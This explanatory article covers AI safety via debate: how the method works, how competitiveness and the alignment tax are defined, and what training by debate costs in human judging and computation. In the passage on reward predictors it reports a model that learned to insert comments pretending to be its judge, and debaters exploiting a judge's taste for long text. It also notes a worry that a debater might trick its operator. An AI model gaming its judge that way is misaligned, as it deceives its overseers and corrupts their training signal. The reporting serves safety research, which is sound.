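# Could AI debate be practical? Early doubts about its cost, its scope and its adoption

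## How AI debate works and who doubted its practicality

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems so that people can supervise them on work too hard for people to check unaided. Two copies of a model defend answers to the same question in short alternating statements, and a judge names the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at the AI company OpenAI. They meant it to contribute to alignment, the problem of getting a system's behaviour to match what people want of it.

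Even if an honest debater would win, AI debate might not be practical. The researchers who proposed it raised this concern themselves, asking how much the training would cost, whether it would make the model weaker, whether debate could cover actions as well as answers, and whether developers would pay for it.

### Judging work one does not understand

People can supervise some tasks by demonstration. They can label a photograph or steer a robot gripper to a block, and a model can learn by copying them. Other tasks are too hard for people to perform but easy for them to judge. Few people could work out the joint movements that make a simulated robot do a backflip, but almost anyone can tell a good attempt from a bad one, and a model can learn from those judgements.

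The difficulty begins where a person can do neither. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gave the examples of a system that acts in a computer-security environment and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. Such a system's answer or plan may contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice. A developer could train a second system to point out flaws, but the supervisor may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real or whether the first system's reply is sound. In a debate, the two systems keep responding to each other until they reach a point the supervisor can settle.

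Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the board game Go. A novice cannot judge a single move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for its best reply, ask the first copy to reply to that, and so on until the game ends, then count the score to see who won. In this sense AlphaZero is already a debate system, with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. The parallel gives some reason to expect superhuman performance from debate training, though most questions people care about lack an exact scoring rule like Go's.

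### The debate game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

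The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater chooses the answer it will defend, unlike a courtroom advocate, who is assigned a side.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and her opponent, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not considered, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind. It does not stop when the judge feels certain, because in this example that would have ended it too early twice.

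Alice and Bob never mention many relevant facts, such as the beaches in Bali or the mild Alaskan summer. The full case for any answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows one path through that tree. If both debaters are strong, each has picked the most damaging reply at every turn, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. For the same reason, a debater is not allowed to change its answer midway. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali was better than Alaska, and Bob should win.

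Debate depends on what "AI Safety via Debate" calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical question, and the claim may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, the paper's hope is that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's equilibria, where neither could do better by changing its strategy.

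Some arguments look too long for this treatment because each step depends on the one before. The proposed remedy is for a debater to commit to an intermediate result and let the opponent choose which half to dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and eventually they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. There are roughly 10<sup>30</sup> numbers of up to 100 binary digits, but it takes only about a hundred halvings to reach a single one. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

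Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, supplies a more general form of this argument. Here the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle only the problems in the class called P. If one model may supply a statement x for H to check, the condition for a "yes" becomes ∃x. H(q, x), or "there is an x that H accepts", and H can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. If an opponent may answer with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), so Alice needs a statement that H will accept whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question,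 debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For any problem in this class, optimal debate before a suitable polynomial-time judge produces the right answer. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, and they do not expect real machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take from it that, in theory, debate would be limited by the strength of the models and the ability to train them, rather than by the judge's weakness.

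### Training the debaters, and using them afterwards

The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. The same network can play both Alice and Bob. The verdict is the reward, so training reinforces whatever led to wins. A new model only has to beat another new model, and each side's task gets harder as the other improves, so nobody has to design a curriculum. By 2018, self-play had produced striking results in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2. "AI safety via debate" notes that no known theory guarantees self-play will settle on optimal play in debate.

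In those games, a computer can determine the winner with very little computation. Debates need human judgment, but people do not have time to judge as many as training is likely to require. The proposed substitute is a reward predictor, a second model that learns from a sample of human verdicts and then judges most of the debates. Its proponents argue that it can be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Developers can check the predictor by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

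The debate doesn't have to run once training is over. At test time, when people put questions to the finished model, the system can stop after step 2, where it states its answer, and nobody argues or judges. A person who asks about vacations receives only the model's opening answer. The reasoning is that a model trained against an equally strong critic should have learned to open with an answer it could defend. The paper adds that the model could still simulate a debate at test time to strengthen its answer. The distinction between training and test time matters a good deal for estimating what debate costs, because the hours people spend judging debates are part of training and need not recur each time someone uses the model.

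The proposal grew out of an attempt to understand an earlier method, amplification. In amplification, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions, the model answers those, and the person combines the results into a full answer. The model is then trained on the original question paired with that answer. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to produce directly what a slower procedure would have produced. The person can then use the improved model to tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the simplest variant as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that same model.

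Beth Barnes, who was working on debate at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) that debate is "pretty closely related" to amplification. In complexity theory, the two correspond to different definitions of the class PSPACE, debate to adversarial games of polynomial length and amplification to recursion of polynomial depth. In standard amplification, a person, or a model trained to imitate one, must think of the subquestion that would expose an error, whereas in debate an opponent as capable as the first debater looks for it. Debate can also need fewer steps. If the judge can rank any two destinations, two turns are enough to find the best vacation, because Bob will beat any lesser choice by naming a better one, so Alice can win only by opening with the best. Amplification would have to keep dividing the list, which takes about twenty levels for a million destinations. Irving and colleagues point out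 that this advantage disappears if amplification uses self-play and trains its questioner as an adversary.

### The one experiment in the proposal

Language models in 2018 were not good enough to hold a debate, so "AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only a few pixels. This extra knowledge stood in for greater intelligence. The judge had been trained beforehand to guess digits from nonzero pixels chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four.

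In the debate version, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each declared its digit at the start, and they then took turns revealing pixels. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not falsify them. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it found more likely. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four.

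Much of that gain came from making the liar commit to a claim in advance. When the liar did not have to commit and could win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The paper treats the version with commitment as closer to the intended form of debate, since a debater in the full game also states an answer first and must stick to it.

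The experiment is little help in estimating the cost of debate, because its debaters were not trained networks. The game was small enough for a search program to play. The program tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, which was not a person. OpenAI also built a website where human debaters could argue over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. It reported that the honest side tended to win when its staff played informally, but gave no figures.

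### Who raised practical doubts, 2018–2020

Debate's inventors were the first to question its practicality in print. In May 2018, Irving and colleagues listed several concerns, including that a model might need extra capacity to debate, beyond what it needs to know the answer, and that debate might fall behind methods that don't rely on human input. OpenAI's announcement on 3 May included a similar warning about the extra computation.

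Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, responded to the paper the same year. Among other things, he asked whether a debate about something as large as a novel or a computer program would need an impractical number of rounds.

OpenAI continued to work on the method itself. In February 2020, *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described a follow-up project in which paid contractors took part in debates. One result was cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent.

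Hubinger's overview followed on 29 May 2020, when he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He assessed eleven proposals, including a version of debate with cross-examination. For each, he asked whether it would be safe and whether it would be competitive, meaning roughly whether a developer could afford it and would want the result. His main practical worry about debate was that a human in the loop limits how much training data a developer can collect.

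On 2 July 2020 a post on the forum LessWrong, *The “AI Debate” Debate*, started an argument over how much such worries should count. The post warned that a debater might trick its operator into running dangerous code, and said that if debate proved safe to run, people could find out by trial whether it was useful. The main reply was that research at this stage has to consider viability as much as safety, and that a scheme like debate is unlikely to be safe unless it is also roughly competitive. A later comment attributes this reply to "Paul", apparently Paul Christiano.

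## What it means for an alignment method to be competitive

An alignment method is competitive if a developer can use it without falling too far behind developers who don't. A method can set developers back by costing more, taking longer, or producing a less capable system, and each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger assessed each of his eleven proposals on four criteria, all of which he considers necessary in any plan for building safe advanced AI with current machine learning. Two of them concern safety. Outer alignment is about whether people would like the result if a model really did pursue its training objective. Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe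 Advanced AI* (2020), he used the example of a model trained to solve mazes. The model may be trying to reach the end of the maze, or it may have some other goal that happened to lead to the end in every training maze but would lead somewhere else in a new one.

The other two criteria concern practicality. A proposal is *training competitive* if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals, or a group of such teams, could use the training procedure without losing all of that lead. It is *performance competitive* if, should the proposal succeed, the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger's example is filling the economic roles people want artificial general intelligence to fill.

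A method can use up part of a team's lead and still be training competitive, as long as some of the lead remains. A six-month delay is therefore acceptable for a developer who is a year ahead, but not for one who is three months ahead. Competitiveness also depends on resources other than time, and in the interview Hubinger mentions effort, energy, computation and data.

Kokotajlo (2020) drew a similar distinction in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, a post for the research project AI Impacts, two months before Hubinger's overview. A comment under the post, apparently by Hubinger, explains why he split competitiveness in two. Researchers need a better training process if a method is too hard to train, and a stronger objective if the system would be of little use even when it succeeded at its objective. Simply calling a method "uncompetitive" would not show which of these it needs. The commenter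 was still calling the second kind "objective competitiveness", and considered switching to "performance competitiveness" because readers might take "objective" as the opposite of "subjective".

### Why a safe proposal can still fail

Hubinger rejects what he calls the "do nothing" proposal, even though doing nothing cannot directly cause a catastrophe. He assumes that other people will build advanced AI anyway, so doing nothing would not reduce the danger from their systems. A good proposal therefore has to reduce the overall risk, and a system can only do that by being useful. The system might show other developers how to build AI safely, help with later alignment research, or give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that they could make sure nobody built a dangerous system afterwards.

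Christiano makes a similar point in his essay *Desiderata for AI alignment*. He writes that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so the only question is how much one has to sacrifice for safety.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that others will build advanced AI. If every country agreed not to and kept to the agreement, there would be no rival systems, and doing nothing would be a reasonable plan. Hubinger leaves such global coordination outside the scope of his overview. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, uses a less demanding definition of solving the problem, which doesn't require developers to keep pace with extremely incautious rivals. He also wants to keep open the option of giving up some of AI's benefits for safety. The two disagree less than it may seem, because Hubinger's test of training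 competitiveness assumes a team that is already ahead.

Christiano's ideal is stricter than either. He would like aligned systems to be as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. More precisely, he would call a method a success if its additional costs are sublinear, meaning that the share of a developer's total spending that goes on alignment should fall towards zero as systems become more powerful. A constant surcharge of 10% would fail this test, even if it were affordable. Debate would do well if roughly the same number of human verdicts were enough for larger and larger models, and badly if that number had to grow in proportion to other costs.

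He sets such a high standard because researchers can easily tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but have great difficulty telling how far behind its users will fall if it isn't. It is then tempting to assume that things will probably be fine. Even so, one comment under Kokotajlo's post gives a more modest target for amplification, an overhead of about 10%. A later comment in the same exchange concedes that the best implementation at the time would not have been competitive.

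### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra money, developer time and computation needed to make sure a system is aligned, plus any performance lost, compared with building an unaligned alternative. This definition comes from LessWrong's reference entry on the term, *Alignment Tax*. At one extreme, the tax is zero, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

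*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its popularity to Christiano. The tax appears on the main slide of a 2019 talk that Christiano (2019) shared on LessWrong in *AI alignment landscape*. In a comment there, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described it as the "extra technical cost for safety" and noted that Christiano applies it only to alignment, not to competence. Training by debate might improve a model's answers as well as its honesty. The share of the expense that goes to better answers would then not count as part of the tax, because a developer would pay for those anyway.

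Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* gives the examples of persuading individual actors and helping groups coordinate so that they all accept it together. The other is to lower the tax, either by speeding up work on algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Finding a way to run debate with fewer human verdicts would lower the tax.

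Lowering the tax also makes it easier to get everyone to accept it. In "Desiderata for AI alignment", Christiano expects society to be able and willing to give up some efficiency for reliable control over AI. But a country that handicapped its own AI industry would risk being overtaken by a less careful one.

Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds around the end of 2022, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

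- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computation that the aligned model needs, each time someone uses it, to make up the difference. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one in order to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback.
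- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of general data, into one that is aligned well enough to release.

His main example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Leike's rough guess is that developing it cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months, though by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three by reusing code and data. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI removed most of that loss by mixing in the kind of data GPT-3 was trained on.

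In everyday use, the performance tax was negative. On average, evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) discusses this possibility more generally and questions whether a tax of zero is the best case.

However, InstructGPT is a weak guide to the cost of debate, because people could judge most of its answers for themselves, while debate is meant for harder tasks. Leike expects these to require AI systems to help with the judging, and he notes that developers were still building the infrastructure for this.

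### Three invented methods

A method can be competitive in one of these senses but not in another, as three invented methods show. Suppose each produces a perfectly safe system. The expensive method triples the cost of training and leaves the product unchanged. The narrow method adds no cost, but its model can only answer questions. The late method gives a normal product at a normal price, but a year after other developers have one.

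Kokotajlo's *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* defines three terms that fit these cases closely. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate, and date-competitive if developers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later.

| Invented method | What it fails in Hubinger's terms | What it fails in Kokotajlo's terms | What it incurs in Leike's terms |
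|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Training competitiveness | Cost-competitiveness | Development tax |
| Narrow | Performance competitiveness | Performance-competitiveness | Performance tax |
| Late | Training competitiveness | Date-competitiveness | Time-to-deployment or development tax |

Whether the expensive method fails Hubinger's test depends on the size of the developer's lead. Suppose that an ordinary training run takes four months and the developer cannot get more computers. Tripling the computation would stretch the run to a year, a delay of eight months. A developer that started a year ahead would still be four months ahead and pass the test, but one that started six months ahead would lose its whole lead. A richer developer might avoid the delay by renting three times as many computers.

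The narrow method fails only if people want more from AI than answers. If they do, more of the same training can't fix the problem, because it improves the model's answers without teaching it to act. Leike's percentage doesn't work well here either, because it assumes that some amount of extra computation would bring the aligned model level with the unaligned one.

Hubinger treats the late method's delay as a training problem because it shortens the developer's lead by a year. Kokotajlo prefers to treat dates separately because their importance varies so much between possible futures. In one of his scenarios, an AI system at a single laboratory improves so quickly that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system was twice as capable and half the price would lose that race if it took 100 days longer. In another, AI gradually takes over the economy across several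 decades, and the date hardly matters. In Leike's terms, the type of tax depends on how the developer spent the year. Time spent aligning a finished pretrained model is a time-to-deployment tax, but if researchers needed the year to invent the method, it fits better as a development tax, where Leike suggests one could also count the alignment field's general research effort.

### Where the doubts about debate belong

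In the Future of Life Institute's interview, Hubinger treats the time people spend judging debates as a matter of training competitiveness, and weighs the difficulty of getting data against the benefits of self-play. This burden may be easier to sustain if it ends with training. One comment under Kokotajlo's post argues that a high cost of building a system is easier to sustain than a high cost of running it, as with methods that might need human approval long after release.

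If a developer ran a full debate for every question that users ask, each answer would require extra computation. This would be a performance tax under Leike's measure, but Hubinger's training competitiveness does not include it. Kokotajlo's notion of cost includes the expense of operating a system, though he expects this to matter much less than the expense of creating it.

Debate could fall short on performance competitiveness in two ways. Training for debate might make a model worse at finding answers, which would make the finished product worse however little the training cost. Debate might also yield only answers and not actions, in which case the product may not cover everything customers want. Hubinger asks in the interview whether answering questions would be enough in "potentially a very competitive marketplace".

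Some doubts can concern either training cost or performance, depending on how the developer responds. Irving and colleagues, for example, worry that debating might take extra capacity. A developer who keeps the model at the same size may get weaker answers, while one who builds a larger model to compensate may keep the quality of the answers but pay more for training. Wei Dai's worry about very long debates can also concern either one. If judges can get through such debates only at great expense, training costs more, and if they can't get through them at all, the model may never learn to handle the questions that need them.

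Trade-offs like these are the main argument for a single measure. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post, apparently Christiano, wrote that developers can usually trade performance against cost, so he preferred to describe a system as "competitive with X% overhead". Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate depends on the circumstances, and illustrated this with made-up figures. In his scenario of gradual economic change, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. In a long struggle between powerful factions, where the cleverest strategy wins, it might be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth.

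Whether developers adopt debate depends on the combined burden of the judging hours, any delay and any loss of ability. Their priorities would also differ. A company selling a cheap, high-volume service might accept slightly weaker answers if debate added little to its costs, while a government that wanted the best possible strategic adviser might pay for the judges but refuse the weaker answers.

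## The cost of training by debate

Training by debate may cost too much because it relies on people's verdicts, and people judge slowly. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that developers using other methods could avoid this expense. Their argument has four steps:

1. Debate needs human verdicts.
2. People can't judge debates nearly as fast as computers can generate them.
3. Another developer could train a system by self-play in a simulated environment, where nobody has to judge anything.
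4. That system would get far more practice in the same time, so debate would fall behind.

The simulated environment wouldn't need to relate closely to human goals. Irving and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and goals can vary independently. For example, a system might learn to plan by playing strategy games against itself without learning anything about what people want. Such a system might be unsafe, but its developer would have it sooner.

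Hubinger thinks the success of self-play in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft suggests that it could be a fairly competitive way to train models in general. But because people have to judge debates, he thinks debate would need much better sample efficiency, meaning that the model would have to learn much more from each verdict.

Simulation can be expensive too. When discussing another proposal, Hubinger points out that training could be very expensive in environments that are hard to simulate, especially if they involve the real world. A board game costs almost nothing to simulate, but a realistic simulation of a company or laboratory would cost a great deal and may not be possible to build. The argument against debate is therefore strongest for abilities that a model can learn in a simple simulation.

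### How many hours of judging?

The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much practice self-play can involve. It began with random moves and used no data from human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports about five million games of self-play. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* puts the figure at 4.9 million games in three days. The program was still improving at that point, and Google DeepMind (2017) reports that it became stronger over 40 days of training.

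Suppose, for illustration, that a debater needed 4.9 million debates and that a person took five minutes to judge each one. The judging would take about 408,000 hours. A thousand people working 40 hours a week could finish in about ten weeks. To finish in three days, the time AlphaGo Zero took to train, about 5,700 people would have to judge around the clock.

If a reward predictor judged 99% of the debates, people would have to judge the remaining 49,000. That would take about 4,080 hours, or roughly a working week for a hundred people.

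However, five minutes may be far too short for the questions debate is meant for, because a judge might have to read a long exchange about an unfamiliar subject and think carefully. The table also shows the result if each verdict took two hours.

| Time per verdict (illustrative) | People judge every debate | People judge 1% of debates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 408,000 hours | 4,080 hours |
| 2 hours | 9.8 million hours | 98,000 hours |

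At 2,000 hours a year, 98,000 hours is 49 years of one person's work. A large company could probably afford that. But 9.8 million hours is 4,900 years of work, and if the judges have to be experts, there may not be enough of them.

The number of debates is even harder to estimate. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go, while a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before its first debate, so it may need much less practice.

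One experiment needed far fewer than 4.9 million verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to debate 1,252 questions about short stories. Each debate had two turns. At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches from the debater they were training, which produced four debates. They compared the judge's verdicts on the four to work out which speeches helped. They did this for both sides of every question and repeated the process once, which comes to about 20,000 verdicts.

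The judge was another model, but people giving those verdicts at five minutes each would have needed about 1,670 hours, less than one person's working year. That figure can't be applied to an advanced system, because a small model held short debates and training raised the judge's accuracy by only four percentage points. Still, the result shows that debate training can have some effect without millions of verdicts.

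Debate also requires more computation because the model has to write more. If every answer and statement is the same length, a debate with two answers and six statements contains eight times as much text as one answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes debate and self-play training as computationally demanding because every prompt leads to several turns among several models. It adds that developers mainly use self-play to generate training data for weaker models, rather than as an alignment method in its own right.

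Some of the extra text is useful for training, because a network that plays both debaters can learn from both sides' statements. But practice at attacking answers may improve the network's own answers less than the same amount of practice at answering.

### Training a model to predict the verdicts

The main reply to the objection about human time is that training can use a reward predictor, which should need relatively few human verdicts if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Irving and colleagues thought this would help, but still expected that it might be hard for debate to compete with training done entirely in simulation.

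Hubinger worries that a predictor could bring its own safety and competitiveness problems. He doesn't say what they would be, but later work suggests some possibilities.

One problem is that the predictor's training data could go out of date. As the debaters improve, they may use arguments unlike any that people have judged. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a similar problem with human feedback in general. Developers usually collect people's ratings separately from training, which causes delays and means that the ratings increasingly concern outputs the current model would no longer produce. A developer could keep paying people to judge new debates, but the number of verdicts would then grow as training went on. That would make it hard for debate to meet Christiano's ideal, under which alignment takes up a shrinking share of a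 developer's spending.

The debaters could also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of behaviour at Google DeepMind when they trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a smaller model as the judge. The judge was an ordinary language model rather than one trained on human verdicts about debates, but it did the same job as a reward predictor.

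In one version of the experiment, the model had no opponent and only had to convince the judge that its answer was correct. It learned to insert comments pretending to be the judge. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost all the time by 60%. The judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell.

Adding a critic to argue against each answer largely prevented this. But when the researchers did not limit the length of the critic's objections, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting objections to 150 words solved the problem, though it left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge by default, at least with current models, unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. Finding restrictions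 that work takes time and repeated training runs, which add to the cost of developing the system.

Their experiment also raises a doubt about whether judging is always easier than debating. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Even after finding a mistake, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem itself. A very weak judge, chosen to save money, may not be able to do this.

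### Doubly-efficient debate

Another way to save human time is to ask people about only a small part of each debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can be expensive, so someone has to check every passage, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would cost far too much.

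The theory describes the work as a procedure with T steps, some of which depend on human judgement. One debater, A, carries out the procedure and writes down every step. The other, B, looks for a mistake and points to one step. The judge checks only that step, asking for a human verdict if necessary. If A did the step correctly, A wins.

The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In the original theory of debate, the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to defend the truth, which no real model could carry out. With this method, the honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

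The table gives the limits for the versions with cross-examination, in which debaters can question separate copies of each other that can't communicate. *l* is the length of a question asked of a person. Each entry shows how fast the cost can grow, ignoring constant factors.

| | People always give the same verdict | People's verdicts vary |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's computation | T log T | K²T log T |
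| Judge's computation | *l* log T | K² + *l* log T |
| Human verdicts per debate | Constant | K² |

If people always give the same verdict on the same question, the number of verdicts doesn't depend on T. A contract ten times as long would be more work for the debaters, but people would still have to judge at most one disputed step.

Real people disagree, so the second version treats their verdicts as partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A has to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. It excludes one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would call that study flawed. If B objects, several people judge the study. A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

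The number K measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in people's judgements. Let M be the procedure, x the problem it is working on, O people's actual judgements and O′ any other set of judgements. The theorem requires that

max<sub>x</sub> |P[M<sup>O</sup>(x) = 1] − P[M<sup>O′</sup>(x) = 1]| < K · max<sub>z</sub> |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

where z is a question put to a person, and 1 means "yes". (The paper uses a supremum, a slightly more general form of maximum.) If K is 2 and no judgement's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of a "yes" at the end must change by less than two points.

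Some procedures are much more sensitive. If a conclusion depends on a thousand judgements, small changes to them in the same direction can add up to a different answer. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to T, and the method saves nothing. The method helps when K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and works best when K doesn't grow with T at all.

A constant number of verdicts can still be very large. For a disputed step, the protocol as printed in the paper requires 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150K rounded up. With K equal to 1 and a natural logarithm, that is about 20 million. This isn't a realistic estimate of how many samples debate would need, since constants in a proof need only be large enough to make the proof work. The paper also has a computer-checked proof with different constants, and it advises readers to trust those if in doubt. The theorem shows how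 the number of verdicts grows, but not that the number would be small enough to be practical.

The theory makes demanding assumptions. The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately. There must also be a written argument that people could check in full, given enough time, and such an argument may not exist for everything an advanced system can work out. The theory allows for verdicts that vary, but it leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about certain questions.

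It also doesn't say how many debates a model needs in training. Doubly-efficient debate could make it realistic to judge a very complex piece of work in five minutes, and people don't have to judge anything when B raises no objection. But a model that needed millions of debates could still produce very many disputes for people to settle, unless a reward predictor settled most of them. Hubinger's concern about sample efficiency therefore remains.

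Running the finished system could also cost more. In the 2018 proposal, the system can stop after giving its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have A and B keep debating after training, without human verdicts, and would trust A's output only if B finds no mistake. Users wouldn't have to wait for a human judge, but each answer would require extra computation.

### Model judges and automatic checks

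Recent experiments have avoided much of the human judging that worried debate's inventors. Kenton and colleagues used no human verdicts in training. Arnesen and colleagues adapted the language model GPT-4-Turbo to act as a judge, using human verdicts from earlier studies instead of collecting new ones. Using a model as judge also made it practical for Kenton and colleagues to average eight verdicts on every debate. At five minutes per verdict, human judges would have needed forty minutes per debate.

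Training by debate still took more computing resources than training one model to convince the same judge. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy. The model learned to solve problems from only about half of each batch of training data, and learned to criticise solutions from the rest. The researchers also had to cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable. They used one network for both roles, so learning one could interfere with learning the other. Two separate networks would have avoided this but required twice the memory. The main text does not give a total in computer-hours.

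Substitutes that needed less computing didn't work as well. In early tests, a ready-made critic that didn't learn during training gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. Two methods without a critic did worse than asking the judge about one ordinary solution. In one, the judge compared two solutions side by side, and in the other, the model had to set out its solution in numbered steps.

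Developers may be able to save money by keeping debates short. The main experiment used one solution and one objection, much less text than the eight pieces in the example above. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate at a lower cost, though they tested existing models rather than training any to debate. The right length also depends on the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the model reply to the objection improved the results when they deliberately weakened the judge, but made no difference with the stronger judge. A developer who saves money with a weaker judge may therefore have to pay for longer debates.

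Meanwhile, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has become common. It needs fewer resources than debate, much like the rival method Irving and colleagues feared. A computer checks whether the model's answer is correct, so nobody has to judge the result, as in Go. For example, the computer may compare the answer with a known solution or run a program against a set of tests.

Kenton and colleagues compared this method with debate on the same mathematics problems. At its best, the model trained with automatic checks got 77.3% of new problems right. The model trained by debate got 74.7%, and the one trained to convince the judge without a critic got 72.6%. Debate is therefore a poor choice when a developer has an answer key, because it costs more and gives worse results. Kenton and colleagues agree that developers would use the correct answers if they had them. They intend debate for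 tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and questions that involve value judgements.

On those tasks, the rival methods need judges too. Elasky and colleagues note that the best models are comparable to the best people in areas where a computer can check the answers, but lag behind in others, such as creative writing and designing scientific experiments. To train models in those weaker areas, developers rely heavily on ratings from human experts or other models. If debate can use the same judge, it adds the cost of generating more text, training for longer and building a more complicated system, but not necessarily thousands of extra hours of human work.

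The extra spending may also make training more reliable. Without a critic, the model in the mathematics experiment reached its best accuracy and then got worse as it learned to fool the judge. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. The researchers could see the decline because they had the correct answers. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, and might release a model worse than an earlier version.

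Automatic checking could still weaken the case for debate if the abilities it produces carry over to other tasks. A developer could train a model on mathematics and programming, where checking is easy, and hope that it also became better at research or legal work. This would be the 2018 argument with mathematics and programming in place of a simulated world. The gap that Elasky and colleagues describe suggests that these abilities don't yet carry over fully, but the gap could narrow.

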